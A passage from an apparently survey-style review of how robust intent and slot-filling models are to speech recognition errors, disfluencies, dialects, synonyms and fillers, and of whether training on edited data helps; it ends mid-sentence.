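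Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2023), in *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding*, also converted the English part of MASSIVE to speech and back to text. They trained separate models for intents and slots, both based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. With either of two text-to-speech programs, slot F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.61, while intent accuracy fell by only four or five points.

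Kubis and colleagues found a larger slot loss than LAUG did (19 points against 11), and their scoring may be part of the reason. They compared the answers with the labels of the original text, so a model that returns "lester" for "Leicester" is presumably marked wrong. This scoring is closer to what a user experiences, but it counts the recogniser's mistakes as the slot model's errors.

When the loop changed a request's text, the intent model gave the same answer before and after 80% to 84% of the time, and the slot model did so 34% to 37% of the time. Up to 10% of the changed answers went from wrong to right, and up to 30% went from one wrong answer to another, so the drop in score understates how often the models' answers changed.

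### People who correct themselves

LAUG also inserts disfluencies into the text of a request. It draws the inserted phrases from Switchboard, the collection of telephone calls, in proportion to how often they occur there. A network trained on those calls chooses where pauses and repeats go. LAUG treats each slot value as a single word, so an "um" never splits "New York".

To find out which kind of disfluency caused the drop, Liu and colleagues left out one kind at a time and scored the models again on MultiWOZ. The last two columns show how many points of F1 each model regained.

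| Disfluency | Example | BERT | MILU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Pause | I want to um go to uh Cambridge | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| False start | I just I want to go to Cambridge | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Repeat | I, I want to go to, go to Cambridge | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Self-corrections account for about two thirds of BERT's total loss of 7.4 points and three quarters of MILU's 7.7. Repeats cost nothing.

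A self-correction is harder than the other disfluencies because it adds a second plausible value to the request. A model that relies on neighbouring words will pick "Liverpool", which comes right after "to", where a destination normally appears, over "Cambridge", which comes after "mean". In another request, the speaker wanted to arrive in "King's College sorry, i mean Cambridge". BERT and GPT-2 both gave the destination as King's College, MILU gave it as "king", and CopyNet gave none. An assistant that misses the destination can ask for it again, but one that returns King's College will look up the wrong place.

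*The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) similarly found that false starts and self-corrections caused most of the loss in translation quality, while filled pauses such as "um" did not. The result for false starts seems to conflict with LAUG's, but LAUG's false start is only a short phrase such as "I just" in front of a complete request, whereas real speakers may abandon one request and begin another. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents that carry out tasks by calling other software, defines a false start as abandoning one request for another and tests whether the agent drops the first. Its recordings of human speakers have separate labels for false starts, self-corrections, fillers, pauses and hesitations.

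Self-corrections in newer tests are also more varied. LAUG puts a phrase such as "sorry, I mean" between the wrong value and the right one, a fairly clear signal for the model. *SpokenUS* (2026), a simulator of spoken users, has a language model write the corrections, following patterns such as "Friday- no, Saturday". In another of its patterns, "7pm... 8pm", only the order of the two times shows which one the speaker wants.

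*Mind the Pause* (2026) reports that even modern language models trained to follow instructions did worse on disfluent transcripts, consistently across languages, in both question answering and translation. Neither task is slot filling, but a voice assistant built on such a model would receive the same kind of transcript.

### Real speakers

Each of LAUG's edited test sets contains one kind of difficulty. The 240 spoken requests on which BERT scored 65.2 show how well the sets represent real use. Liu and colleagues collected them by asking people to express each of 120 combinations of intents and slots in two ways and to record themselves on their own computers, with whatever noise there was in the room. The table gives F1 for intents and slots together.

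| Model | Clean test set | Average of the four edited sets | Real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.4 | 87.0 | 65.2 |
| MILU | 91.3 | 84.3 | 63.6 |

The edited sets suggest that BERT would lose about 6.5 points outside the laboratory. It lost 28.2, more than four times as much.

Liu and colleagues explain the gap by the fact that a real request can combine several difficulties. A rough calculation supports this, as BERT's losses on the four edited sets add up to 25.8 points, close to its loss on real speech, and MILU's add up to 28.2, against a real loss of 27.8. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since nobody measured whether pauses, rewording and self-corrections were as common in the real speech as in LAUG's edits. In the manual check of BERT's errors, only 12 of 48 involved more than one difficulty, and the checkers attributed 14 to causes other than wording, speech or noise.

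The count of 48 errors seems low for an F1 of 65.2. If BERT had made mistakes on only 48 of the 240 requests, it would have got four fifths of them entirely right, and F1 would normally be much higher. The 48 errors may therefore be only part of the total, which makes the breakdown of their causes less certain.

The published examples show that the models can fail in very different ways. When one user said "seventeen o'clock", BERT returned only "seventeen". When another said "please", the speech recogniser transcribed it as "police", and MILU added "police" as a second destination. A third asked "How much should I pay for the train ticket?", and both BERT and MILU found no request, although the sentence contains no speech or recognition error.

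Kubis and colleagues found that using synthesised speech instead of recordings made no significant difference to their method's results. A computer voice may therefore reproduce recognition errors fairly well, but it can only read out the wording already in the dataset. LAUG's speakers chose their own words, and variety of wording was the largest single cause of errors in the error check. Tests that edit existing requests would then show which kinds of error a model handles badly, but greatly underestimate how often it will fail.

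There is a similar gap between scripted and real conversations in call centres. In *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to extract slots from calls. They compared its F1 on correct transcripts with its F1 on transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They also trained Qwen2-Audio, a larger model that takes the audio directly.

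| Test calls | Llama, correct text | Llama, Whisper transcript | Qwen2-Audio, audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0.916 | 0.787 | 0.863 |
| Real, with familiar slot types | 0.891 | 0.644 | 0.757 |

Using a speech recogniser lowered scores by 13 points on scripted calls and 25 on real ones. The model did almost as well on correct transcripts of the real calls as on the scripted ones, so the sound of the real calls caused more difficulty than their wording, unlike in LAUG's error check. The two studies need not conflict, since Hacioglu and colleagues trained on about 31,000 calls, which probably taught the model many more ways of phrasing a request. Qwen2-Audio recovered roughly half of the loss, but it is a larger model, so the gain does not come only from skipping the transcript.

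### German and English dialect by rule

Dialect changes many parts of a sentence at once, though the speaker has made no mistake. Artemova, Blaschke and Plank (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties*, drew on more than thirty linguistic works to write 18 rules that turn standard German into colloquial or regional German. Software analyses the grammar of each request, and the rules then rearrange the request.

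| Rule | Standard German | After the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname first | Franz Kafka | Kafka Franz | a person's name |
| Article before a name | Franz Kafka | der Franz Kafka | "the Franz Kafka" |
| Different preposition | nach München | auf München | to Munich |
| Command with "do" | räum auf | tu aufräumen | tidy up |

Two native speakers rated the naturalness of 200 rewritten sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, with average scores of 3.9 and 4.6. They disagreed most about a rule that reorders verbs at the end of a clause, which one rater consistently scored 1 and the other 5. That word order is regional, and neither rater came from a region that uses it, though one knew it from the linguistic literature. Artemova and colleagues acknowledge that a test set mixing features from all over the German-speaking area therefore represents no actual speaker.

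The researchers trained six multilingual language models on English examples of the tasks and tested them on German, using four datasets that included MASSIVE and a multilingual version of ATIS. The table shows average scores on standard German and the average drop after the researchers applied all 18 rules. The English rows come from a parallel test with 118 existing rules that turn standard American English into Urban African American Vernacular English.

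| Test | Clean score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| German, intent accuracy | 76.4 | 4.6 |
| German, slot F1 | 69.4 | 21.6 |
| English, intent accuracy | 90.5 | 2.5 |
| English, slot F1 | 89.8 | 49.4 |

Models still detect the intent because the rules change grammar and leave words like "alarm" or "weather" alone. Slots depend more on word order and neighboring words. When a rule put surnames first, models often split "Merkel Angela" into two people. When a rule changed the preposition before a city, they often chose the wrong slot type, and when a rule added an auxiliary verb, they often tagged the verb as a slot. In German, rules that changed word order harmed slot filling the most.

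Much of the German drop comes from the models' limited ability in German. When Artemova and colleagues trained on standard German examples instead of English ones, the slot drop shrank from about 21.4 points to 6.3 on the same three datasets, while the intent drop stayed at 4.6.

The slot scores may also overstate the harm. In English, a single rule lowers slot F1 by 9.9 points on average, which seems too much for rules that each concern one construction, unless the average covers only the requests that a rule changed. On the German version of ATIS, with models trained on German, a single rule lowers the slot scores of four of the six models more on average than all 18 rules together. Slot tags that ended up on the wrong words when words moved could cause results like these, and the raters would not have noticed, because they judged only whether the sentences sounded natural. Misplaced tags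 would not affect the intent scores.

### Written and spoken dialect from real speakers

Intent accuracy fell much more on real dialect. Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, trained models on standard German requests from MASSIVE and tested them on the same requests translated into Bavarian by humans. mDeBERTa lost 36.7 points of intent accuracy, compared with 6.0 points under the 18 rules in the rule-based study, which also trained it on German MASSIVE. The two studies used different numbers of intents (10 and 60), but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

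Spelling probably explains more of it. The rules change only grammar, while written Bavarian follows pronunciation and has no standard spelling. In one example, the German "anzurufen" ("to call") is "ozumruafa" in Bavarian. A text model breaks such a word into unfamiliar fragments, as BERT does with "WOULD".

Blaschke and colleagues therefore asked whether a model would do better on audio than on text. A native speaker of both German and Bavarian recorded 412 requests in each variety. One kind of system transcribed the audio with a speech recogniser and passed the text to a text model, and another classified the audio directly. The table shows intent accuracy on these requests, and its first three rows are averages over several models.

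| System | German | Bavarian | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model on written requests | 81.8 | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| Recogniser, then text model | 77.1 | 52.5 | 24.6 |
| Speech model, previously trained to transcribe | 74.7 | 63.5 | 11.2 |
| Whisper large-v3, the best speech model | 82.7 | 72.5 | 10.2 |

On average, the text models did best on German and the speech models did best on Bavarian. Even the best recogniser had a word error rate of about 67% on the Bavarian recordings, against 8% on the German ones. Recognisers that turned dialect into standard German helped the text model, while weaker ones produced nonsense. Blaschke and colleagues suggest that speech models handle dialect better because they process continuous sound instead of splitting their input into pieces from a fixed list. One speaker made all the recordings behind this table. The study did not test slot filling,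 so it does not show whether speech models would also be better at filling slots in dialect.

English accents also remain a problem. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and found that scores fell further for minority accents than for standard ones. *τ-Voice* (2026) used simulated customers to measure the effect of accents on complete voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Accents reduced performance more than background noise or interruptions did, but the effect varied widely between companies, and xAI's agent lost 38% of the performance it had under clean conditions. In the benchmark's opening example, the agent mishears a customer's name, so the identity check fails before the agent can act on the request.

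## Do the drops show that models rely on surface patterns?

Fillers, synonyms, misspellings and full stops all lower the scores of intent and slot models. A common explanation is that the models rely on surface patterns, regularities of word choice or position that predict the label in a dataset without carrying the meaning. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues draw this conclusion from the NATURE scores and present their operators as a way to find out which patterns a model exploits. The reasoning has four steps:

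1. The edit leaves the meaning of the request unchanged, so the correct labels stay the same.
2. The model labels the original request correctly and the edited one wrongly.
3. The model's answer therefore depended on something other than the meaning.
4. Whatever the edit altered, such as the last words or a verb, is what the model was relying on.

Adding a full stop or "if you can" to a request nearly always preserves its meaning, but the meaning often changes when a program swaps a verb.

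If the meaning does survive, the third step follows, but it doesn't show that models rely on surface patterns. "Something other than the meaning" also covers a simple failure to process unusual wording. A model might interpret ordinary requests well and fail on an odd one, as a good reader stumbles over smudged print.

The fourth step is the weakest, because every edit changes more than one thing. Adding "if you can" to "show me the painting called fool for love" moves the title away from the end of the request, puts unfamiliar words next to it and makes the request longer. Any of these changes could cause the error.

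The wrong answers help to distinguish between explanations for the drops. If a model relies on a pattern, its errors should be the ones that the pattern predicts, whereas a model that is merely confused could make any kind of error.

### Errors that follow the training data

The "flight" and "plane" errors on ATIS best fit the view that models rely on surface patterns, because the wrong answer, "aircraft", is the label that "plane" predicts in the training data. But Sengupta and colleagues give this only as an example and don't count how many of the synonym errors are of this kind.

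The evidence about position is also fairly specific. NATURE's operators insert almost the same filler words before and after the verb, but on SNIPS, Stack-Propagation's frame accuracy falls 22 points further when the filler comes after the verb. Sengupta and colleagues' model tagged a full stop as part of a city, which is also the error to expect from a model that has learned to keep tagging after a city name.

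Synonyms hurt models on ATIS but not on SNIPS, which Sengupta and colleagues attribute to the narrow wording of ATIS. But closing fillers lower Stack-Propagation's frame accuracy by more than twice as many points on SNIPS as on ATIS, even though SNIPS has the richer vocabulary. A small vocabulary therefore can't be the general cause of fragility.

The results suggest that each dataset leaves a model weak where its requests are uniform. ATIS requests use few different words for the same thing, while SNIPS requests nearly always end in a slot value. If the models were simply bad at anything new, we would expect the same dataset to show the larger drop for both synonyms and fillers. This evidence is not decisive, because it covers only two datasets and the synonym and filler results come from different teams and different models.

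### Heat-maps of failed requests

Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues also looked for surface patterns directly, using LIME heat-maps of Stack-Propagation's errors on SNIPS. LIME repeatedly deletes random words from an input and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight, which the heat-map shows as a shade of colour.

The weights varied little from word to word, with only slightly more on verbs, nouns and the words at either end. In requests with a closing filler, the filler words often had high weights, especially those that are rare in the dataset, such as "if".

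This is weaker support than it looks, because the heat-maps show only requests that the model got wrong. If adding "if you can" turned a right answer into a wrong one, deleting those words will tend to bring the right answer back, so LIME will give them a high weight whatever caused the error. Heat-maps of requests that the model got right despite a filler would provide a comparison.

The paper also mislabels the LIME weights as "self-attention". Attention weights are numbers inside a network that control how much each word's vector draws on the others. LIME doesn't use the network's internal values and estimates only how the output changes when words are removed. The heat-maps therefore can't show what the model attends to, or that it tracks position itself.

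### What critics found in ATIS and SNIPS

Doubts about the benchmarks predate these tests. *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?* (Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck, 2010) noted that error rates had already fallen below 5% on both tasks and examined the remaining errors. According to Niu and Penn, the paper criticised the models of the time, which worked from short word sequences, for fitting every request to a known sample and ignoring the wider context.

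Béchet and Raymond (2018) returned to the question for neural networks in *Is ATIS Too Shallow to Go Deeper*. Niu and Penn report that the study found that faults in the human labels accounted for about half of the errors the best slot models still made, and that ATIS was too "shallow" for deeper networks to gain anything more from it. Some labels were missing, and some swapped the departure and arrival cities. Others gave only one reading of an ambiguous request, or marked a detail only the first time it occurred.

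Besides the 46 test requests with wrong labels, Niu and Penn found another 46 in which the placeholder "UNK" replaces a rare word, so that "What is UNK?" appears five times in the test set. Some test labels also contradict the training data. "Noon" is always labeled as a time in training, but four test requests label it as a period of the day, so a model that has learned this pattern correctly is marked wrong on them. Fixing the labels and removing the UNK requests cut the errors of five neural networks by 19% to 52%.

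Niu and Penn also tested whether the networks had memorised which names go with which roles. In ATIS, Toronto is a departure or arrival city but never a stopover. They replaced every name in the test requests with another of the same type that had never appeared in that role, so Toronto could become a stopover. The table gives slot F1 for the networks, none of which had BERT's pretraining, and for Niu and Penn's handwritten grammar.

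| Model | Original test | Repaired test | Names in new roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 93.6 | 95.8 | 92.3 |
| LSTM | 93.9 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Encoder-decoder | 94.8 | 95.8 | 91.9 |
| Self-attentive LSTM | 94.9 | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Encoder-decoder with "focus" | 95.0 | 97.6 | 84.3 |
| Hand-written grammar | 93.0 | 95.8 | 92.9 |

Niu and Penn conclude that the networks overfit to the names. This is hard to dispute for the "focus" model, which falls 13.3 points below its repaired score. The other four networks lose between 3.2 and 3.9 points, but the grammar loses 2.9 even though it has no statistics about which cities serve as stopovers. Something else about the new names must therefore make the test harder, perhaps that the grammar's dictionary lacks some of them, and it could also explain most of the four networks' losses.

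SNIPS has attracted less scrutiny. In their later paper, *Benchmarking benchmarks*, Béchet and Raymond point out that differences between systems on ATIS and SNIPS are often too small to be statistically significant and can come from biases in data collection or labelling. The two datasets nevertheless remained the usual English benchmarks for joint models, as *New Semantic Task for the French Spoken Language Understanding MEDIA Benchmark* (2024) notes.

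### Wrong labels and broken words

Wrong labels could account for the whole fall in intent accuracy on NATURE's mixed Random set and for some of the harm from verb swaps. They can't explain the effect of a full stop, which doesn't change the intent.

The old faults in ATIS can't explain much of the drops either. The clean and edited test sets share them, so they mostly cancel out in the difference between scores. Even if a model had got all 92 faulty requests right before an edit and all wrong afterwards, its frame accuracy would have fallen by only about 10 points. Closing fillers lowered Stack-Propagation's frame accuracy on ATIS by 32 points, and a change of final punctuation lowered it by 43.

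A second alternative explanation is that the drops come from the tokeniser, the program that splits words into the pieces a model reads. This accounts well for the effect of capitals and misspellings, which reach BERT as strings of fragments. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, provide more direct evidence from a system that writes replies in technical support chats. When they fed it pieces of words instead of whole words, it became robust to grammatical errors without any training on them.

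But "if you can", "plane" and the full stop are all common enough that BERT doesn't split them into pieces. The Bi-Model doesn't split words at all, and closing fillers lowered its score on ATIS by 32.5 points, almost exactly as much as they lowered Stack-Propagation's.

### Is the input just unfamiliar?

The most serious competing explanation for the drops is unfamiliarity, since any edit makes a request less like the training data. To measure how much unfamiliarity matters on unedited requests, Bechet, Raymond and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Predict How Challenging Spoken Language Understanding Corpora Are*, trained six slot models, three with BERT and three without pretraining. They called a word difficult unless all six models labelled it correctly. About 54% of ATIS test requests and 65% of SNIPS test requests contained at least one difficult word.

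They then trained a classifier to predict which words would be difficult, using features that did not identify the words. Some features described ambiguity, such as how many labels a word can take. Others described coverage, meaning how often the word occurs in the training data, how often it occurs there with that label, and whether the word pairs around it also occur there. Coverage features accounted for 86.9% of the weight in the classifier's decisions about difficult words on ATIS, 62.8% on SNIPS, and only 15.6% on MEDIA, a set of French hotel requests.

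On the two English benchmarks, difficulty comes mainly from gaps in the training data. But the classifier found only 23% of the difficult words on ATIS and 42% on SNIPS, so much of the difficulty remains unexplained. Coverage also looks more important than it would for BERT models alone, because three of the models had no pretraining and learned only from the training requests.

Unfamiliarity explains why "tua" or a Bavarian spelling causes errors. It can also explain much of the filler result, because the word pair "love if" is unlikely to appear in any SNIPS title request. It can't explain why "plane", which occurs in the training data, makes models favour one particular wrong intent. Unfamiliar words alone also can't explain why "like" does more harm after the verb than before it, though unfamiliar word pairs might.

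The two accounts overlap. If a model errs because a word rarely had a certain label in training, it is relying on the pairing of words and labels, which is a surface pattern. A strong claim about surface patterns needs evidence of errors that follow a known regularity, not just a drop in the average score. The published examples of "plane" and the tagged full stop are errors of this kind.

How often unfamiliar wording matters in use is a separate question. Bechet and colleagues also examined requests to Djingo, a home voice assistant from the French telecoms company Orange. About 77% of the requests in their test set, a random sample from one week, also appeared word for word in the training data, compared with 1.9% for ATIS and 0.9% for SNIPS. Users of a simple assistant repeat the same short commands, so a model that has only memorised them will handle most requests well but do worse on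 the rest.

### Answers that should change

All the tests so far check for answers that change when they should stay the same. A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the meaning changes. The table shows how three hypothetical models respond to three flight requests.

| Request | Correct intent | Always answers "flight" | Follows one key word | Understands the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
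| show me flights from Boston to Denver | flight | flight | flight | flight |
| show me planes from Boston to Denver | flight | flight | aircraft | flight |
| what do flights from Boston to Denver cost | airfare | flight | flight | airfare |

An invariance test compares the top two requests. A model that understands them passes, but so does a model that ignores its input, and only the cost question distinguishes the two. Scoring against the correct labels doesn't solve the problem, because a program that always answers "flight" gets the same score before and after every harmless edit. A designer who picked the model with the smallest drop in score would choose that program.

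Niu and Bansal found real models with this fault. They edited technical support chats in ways that should not affect the reply, and in ways that should, such as adding "not" or turning "install" into "uninstall". They scored each reply by how well its technical verbs matched those in the human reply to the original message. The model's F1 was 5.9 on the original messages and 4.3 when a program paraphrased them. It was 6.1 with negation added and 5.9 with antonyms. The replies were therefore sensitive to paraphrasing but barely affected by these changes of meaning. Scores this low have little room to fall, but the drop under paraphrasing shows that the measure could still detect a change.

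Their other case is a pair of chatbots that each hold a private list and must find the one entry they share. None of the edits that had worked on the support chats affected these bots, so by the usual measure they would be very robust. Niu and Bansal then replaced the conversation's words with random ones, in one version keeping only the entity names. They concluded that the model, DynoNet, ignores everything in the conversation except those names.

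Contrast sets test for this failure. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) define a contrast set in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* as a small group of inputs close to an existing test example, with correct labels that usually differ from the original's. Experts write these inputs without consulting any model, so that the set doesn't just target one model's particular errors. A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every item right, including the original.

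Researchers built contrast sets for ten language datasets, none of them for intents or slots. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. The researchers also took the test themselves, answering only items that someone else had written, and scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. Most tests of intent and slot models lack this human comparison.

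Their result on grammar shows how inattention affects scores. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A leading parser, a program that works out such links, got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited versions right, but got both sentences in a pair right only 17.3% of the time. That figure would have been about 30% if success on one sentence had been independent of success on the other, and the lowest possible figure given the two scores is 10.7%. The parser mostly chose by the words before the phrase and kept its choice when the phrase changed.

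Contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near a given example, but, as Gardner and colleagues stress, passing them doesn't prove that it is right there, because nobody can write every possible variation.

NATURE produced some contrast examples by accident, such as the swap of "add tune" for "play tune". If the label were corrected, that pair would test whether a model uses the verb to predict the intent.

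Writing such pairs by hand took Gardner and colleagues one to three minutes each for most datasets. They doubted that programs could write them, because changing a label reliably requires a system that can already perform the task. Language models have since made automatic generation practical. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) uses them to write contrast sets, and *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses them to replace a single detail in a user's request. The 2026 paper also uses a second check to reject any replacement that changes more than that detail, such as turning "48" into "48 of her closest friends".

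Replacing a detail is not enough to test slot tags, however, because "Boston" and "Denver" take the same tag in the same place. Swapping "from" and "to" would be a better test. "Flights from Boston to Denver" becomes "flights to Boston from Denver", and both cities change roles. The swap doesn't add unfamiliar words, break words into pieces or change the length, so these factors would not easily explain why a model kept its old tags.

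## Does training on edited requests make models robust?

If gaps in the training data cause many of these errors, filling the gaps should remove them. Data augmentation, the usual method, adds edited copies of the training requests, with their labels, to the training set. This usually raises scores on edited tests, but the model may have learned either a general rule or only how to handle specific edits. For example, a model trained on requests that end in "if you can" may learn that the end of a request need not belong to a slot, or it may only learn to ignore those three words.

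One way to tell whether training on edited requests makes a model robust is to check how much the test edits differ from the training edits. In some experiments the same program made both, while in others programs made the training edits and people wrote the test, which is much harder to pass by memorising the training edits.

### General-purpose edits

Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues retrained their models with NLPaug, an existing library of text edits unrelated to NATURE. For each training and tuning request, a program applied one of six edits at random and added the edited copy, which doubled the data. The edits were keyboard slips, common misspellings, synonyms, antonyms and two ways of choosing a replacement word automatically. None added a filler. The table shows Stack-Propagation's frame accuracy before and after retraining.

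| Test set | ATIS: before | After | SNIPS: before | After | NLU-ED: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2 | 83.3 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 67.8 | 66.2 |
| Random | 66.5 | 69.2 | 53.8 | 64.4 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| Hard | 34.9 | 54.0 | 12.9 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 40.7 |

The figures above come from the paper's full results. Its summary table lists the SNIPS Random scores as 39.0 and 48.2, but those are the Bi-Model's scores.

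The large gains are on the Hard sets and are difficult to interpret. About three quarters of the ATIS Hard edits are word replacements, and so are several of the training edits, as Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues acknowledge. On SNIPS, just over half of the Hard requests end in a closing phrase. A model could score 27.1% there while failing every request with a closing phrase, because the other edits make up 47.7% of the set. The paper doesn't give scores for each type of edit after retraining, so readers can't tell whether fillers became any less harmful.

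The Hard sets also favour any retrained model because they contain the edits on which JointBERT did worst. A model trained on different data is likely to do worst on somewhat different edits.

On the Random sets, which don't have this problem, the average gain is 4.4 points. The gap between clean and edited scores narrows from 21.6 points to 14.8, but about a third of that reduction comes from the clean score falling. The Bi-Model lost more clean accuracy, about seven points on SNIPS.

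Some of the training edits were wrong. The antonym method turned "find a tv series called armageddon summer" into "lose a tv series called armageddon summer" and kept the search label. A model that trains on such pairs learns to pay less attention to verbs. That would raise its score on NATURE, which also keeps the old intent when "add tune" becomes "play tune".

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

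Sengupta and colleagues separated training edits from test edits more cleanly. Trained staff had written most of the test edits, so the team used programs to make the training edits. The programs abbreviated words by rules such as dropping vowels ("ppl" for "people"), swapped in WordNet synonyms, using a language model to pick the most fluent, and paraphrased requests by translating them into Chinese and back. The team then trained their BERT joint model on one kind of noise at a time and tested it on all of them. The table shows some of the results on ATIS.

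| Added to the training data | Intent accuracy: synonyms | Intent accuracy: paraphrases | Slot F1: abbreviations | Slot F1: misspellings | Slot F1: capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.8 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 86.5 | 22.7 |
| Synonyms | 90.5 | 91.0 | 78.3 | 87.7 | 24.2 |
| Paraphrases | 91.8 | 91.4 | 75.6 | 85.9 | 27.3 |
| Abbreviations | 78.1 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 36.2 |
| Misspellings | 81.7 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 94.6 | 50.1 |
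| Capitals | 82.3 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 88.4 | 94.9 |
| Mixture of all kinds | 91.7 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

Training on paraphrases raised accuracy on synonyms from 76.8% to 91.8%, slightly more than training on synonyms did. Sengupta and colleagues call this cross-noise robustness transfer and present it as their central finding. Training on either synonyms or paraphrases helps with the other, and the same is true of abbreviations and misspellings, which both break words into fragments that BERT has rarely seen. Sengupta and colleagues say that training on other kinds of noise doesn't help with capitals, but in their results, training on misspellings more than doubled slot F1 on capitalised ATIS requests.

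New words in the training requests can explain part of the gain on synonyms. If some training requests for flights say "plane", the model can no longer treat "plane" as proof that the user is asking about aircraft. But training on capitals, which introduces no new words, also raised accuracy on synonyms by 5.5 points. Randomly splitting words into smaller pieces during training, such as "fly" into "f" and "ly", raised it by twice as much, from 76.8% to 87.8%. Perhaps anything that makes "flight" a less dependable clue pushes the model to use the rest of the sentence. Some of the gain may also come from unstable scores, since the same team's earlier paper reported 57.6% without training on edited requests.

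Testing a model on forms it never saw is a good way to measure whether it has learned more than the training edits. The programs' rules produced 74% of the abbreviations that the staff had used on SNIPS but only 40% of those used on ATIS. After training on abbreviations, the ATIS model got the intent right for only 88.2% of abbreviated requests, against about 98% of clean ones. Slot F1 recovered much better, so the missing words seem to have hurt mainly intent detection.

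Sengupta and colleagues also continued BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia and books with 5% of words misspelled, before training it on labelled requests. This raised slot F1 on misspelled ATIS requests only from 86.5 to 86.8, whereas adding misspellings to the labelled training requests raised it to 94.6.

### How much of the average gain is capitals?

The paper's main result is that training on the mixture, which used capitals at a rate of 50% and each other kind of noise at 10% to 20%, raised intent accuracy by 10.8 points and slot F1 by 15 on average over the noisy tests. Capitals had been by far the most damaging edit, so scores on capitalized requests had the most room to improve. The table shows results for capitals separately from those for the other kinds of noise.

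| | ATIS intent | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent | SNIPS slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain over all noisy sets, in points | 8.4 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 15.9 |
| Share of the total gain from capitals | 44% | 72% | 96% | 90% |
| Average gain over the other sets, in points | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

On SNIPS, nearly all of the improvement comes from handling text in capitals better, which lower-casing would also achieve. Capitals are also the only kind of noise for which the training and test edits follow the same rule. The rest of the gain is mostly 7.6 points of slot F1 on abbreviations and 3.4 on misspellings, but the model loses 1.2 points on clean requests.

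The benefit is larger on ATIS, especially for intents, but the mixture slightly lowered slot F1 on paraphrases and synonyms. It is also somewhat unclear how the team chose the proportions. The main text says they used a validation set, but the appendix says they picked noise rates by performance on the "control and treatment sets", the paper's name for its clean and noisy test sets. If the appendix is right, the final scores are a little too high.

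### Four kinds of edit that barely help one another

The LAUG experiments suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues retrained their models on MultiWOZ with an equal mix of word edits, paraphrases, speech recognition errors and disfluencies, and repeated the training without one of the four kinds. The table gives BERT's F1 for intents and slots together on each edited test set.

| Edited test set | Original training data | Plus the other three kinds | Plus all four kinds |
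|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 90.96 | 90.94 | 92.23 |
| Paraphrases | 88.51 | 88.62 | 89.45 |
| Speech recognition | 82.35 | 83.48 | 89.86 |
| Disfluencies | 85.98 | 85.22 | 92.71 |

Training on three kinds of edit had almost no effect on how well the model handled the fourth. The model improved on disfluencies by 6.7 points when it had trained on them, but got slightly worse when it had trained on the other three kinds instead. MILU, the recurrent network without pretraining, shows the same pattern.

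After training on all four kinds of edits, BERT does nearly as well on disfluent requests as on clean ones (92.7 against 93.3). This may overstate its robustness, because LAUG draws its correction phrases, such as "sorry, I mean", from the same source for training and testing. A model can learn that such a phrase cancels the value before it, but that would not help when a speaker says "7pm... 8pm" without one.

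The 240 requests from real speakers are a better test. Retraining raised BERT's F1 on these from 65.2 to 69.1 and MILU's from 63.6 to 66.8. It closed 64% of BERT's gap between clean requests and the four edited sets, but only 14% of its gap between clean requests and real speech. Even that gain was partly due to the speech recogniser, DeepSpeech2, which transcribed both the real recordings and the synthetic ones in the training data.

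Training on requests paraphrased by a program taught BERT very little about how people phrase things. In a manual check, its total errors fell from 48 to 44 after the training. Errors involving the characteristics of speech fell from 14 to 11 and those involving noise from 12 to 10, but errors caused by the variety of people's wording fell only from 21 to 20.

Why did Sengupta and colleagues find so much transfer and the LAUG team so little? The main reason is probably the choice of edits. 

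Training on one kind of edit can only help with another if both expose the same fault. Synonyms and paraphrases both remove the word "flight" from ATIS requests, and abbreviations and misspellings both break words into fragments. LAUG's four kinds of edit, however, were chosen to cover different difficulties. Most of the harm from disfluencies comes from self-corrections, which put a second plausible city in the request, and training on synonyms won't teach a model which city to pick.

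The benefit of this training also depends on the dataset. Because much of the ATIS loss came from a few learned associations, many different kinds of training could repair it at once. MultiWOZ has more varied wording, and synonyms lowered BERT's score there by only about half a point before training on edited requests.

### Training for the same answer to both versions

Ordinary augmentation treats a request and its edited copy as two separate examples with the same labels. Consistency training adds a penalty whenever the model's outputs for the two versions differ.

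Einolghozati and colleagues did this in 2019 with a method called adversarial logit pairing. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier computes before it turns them into probabilities. The researchers translated each training request into Spanish or Czech and back, and added this term to the training loss:

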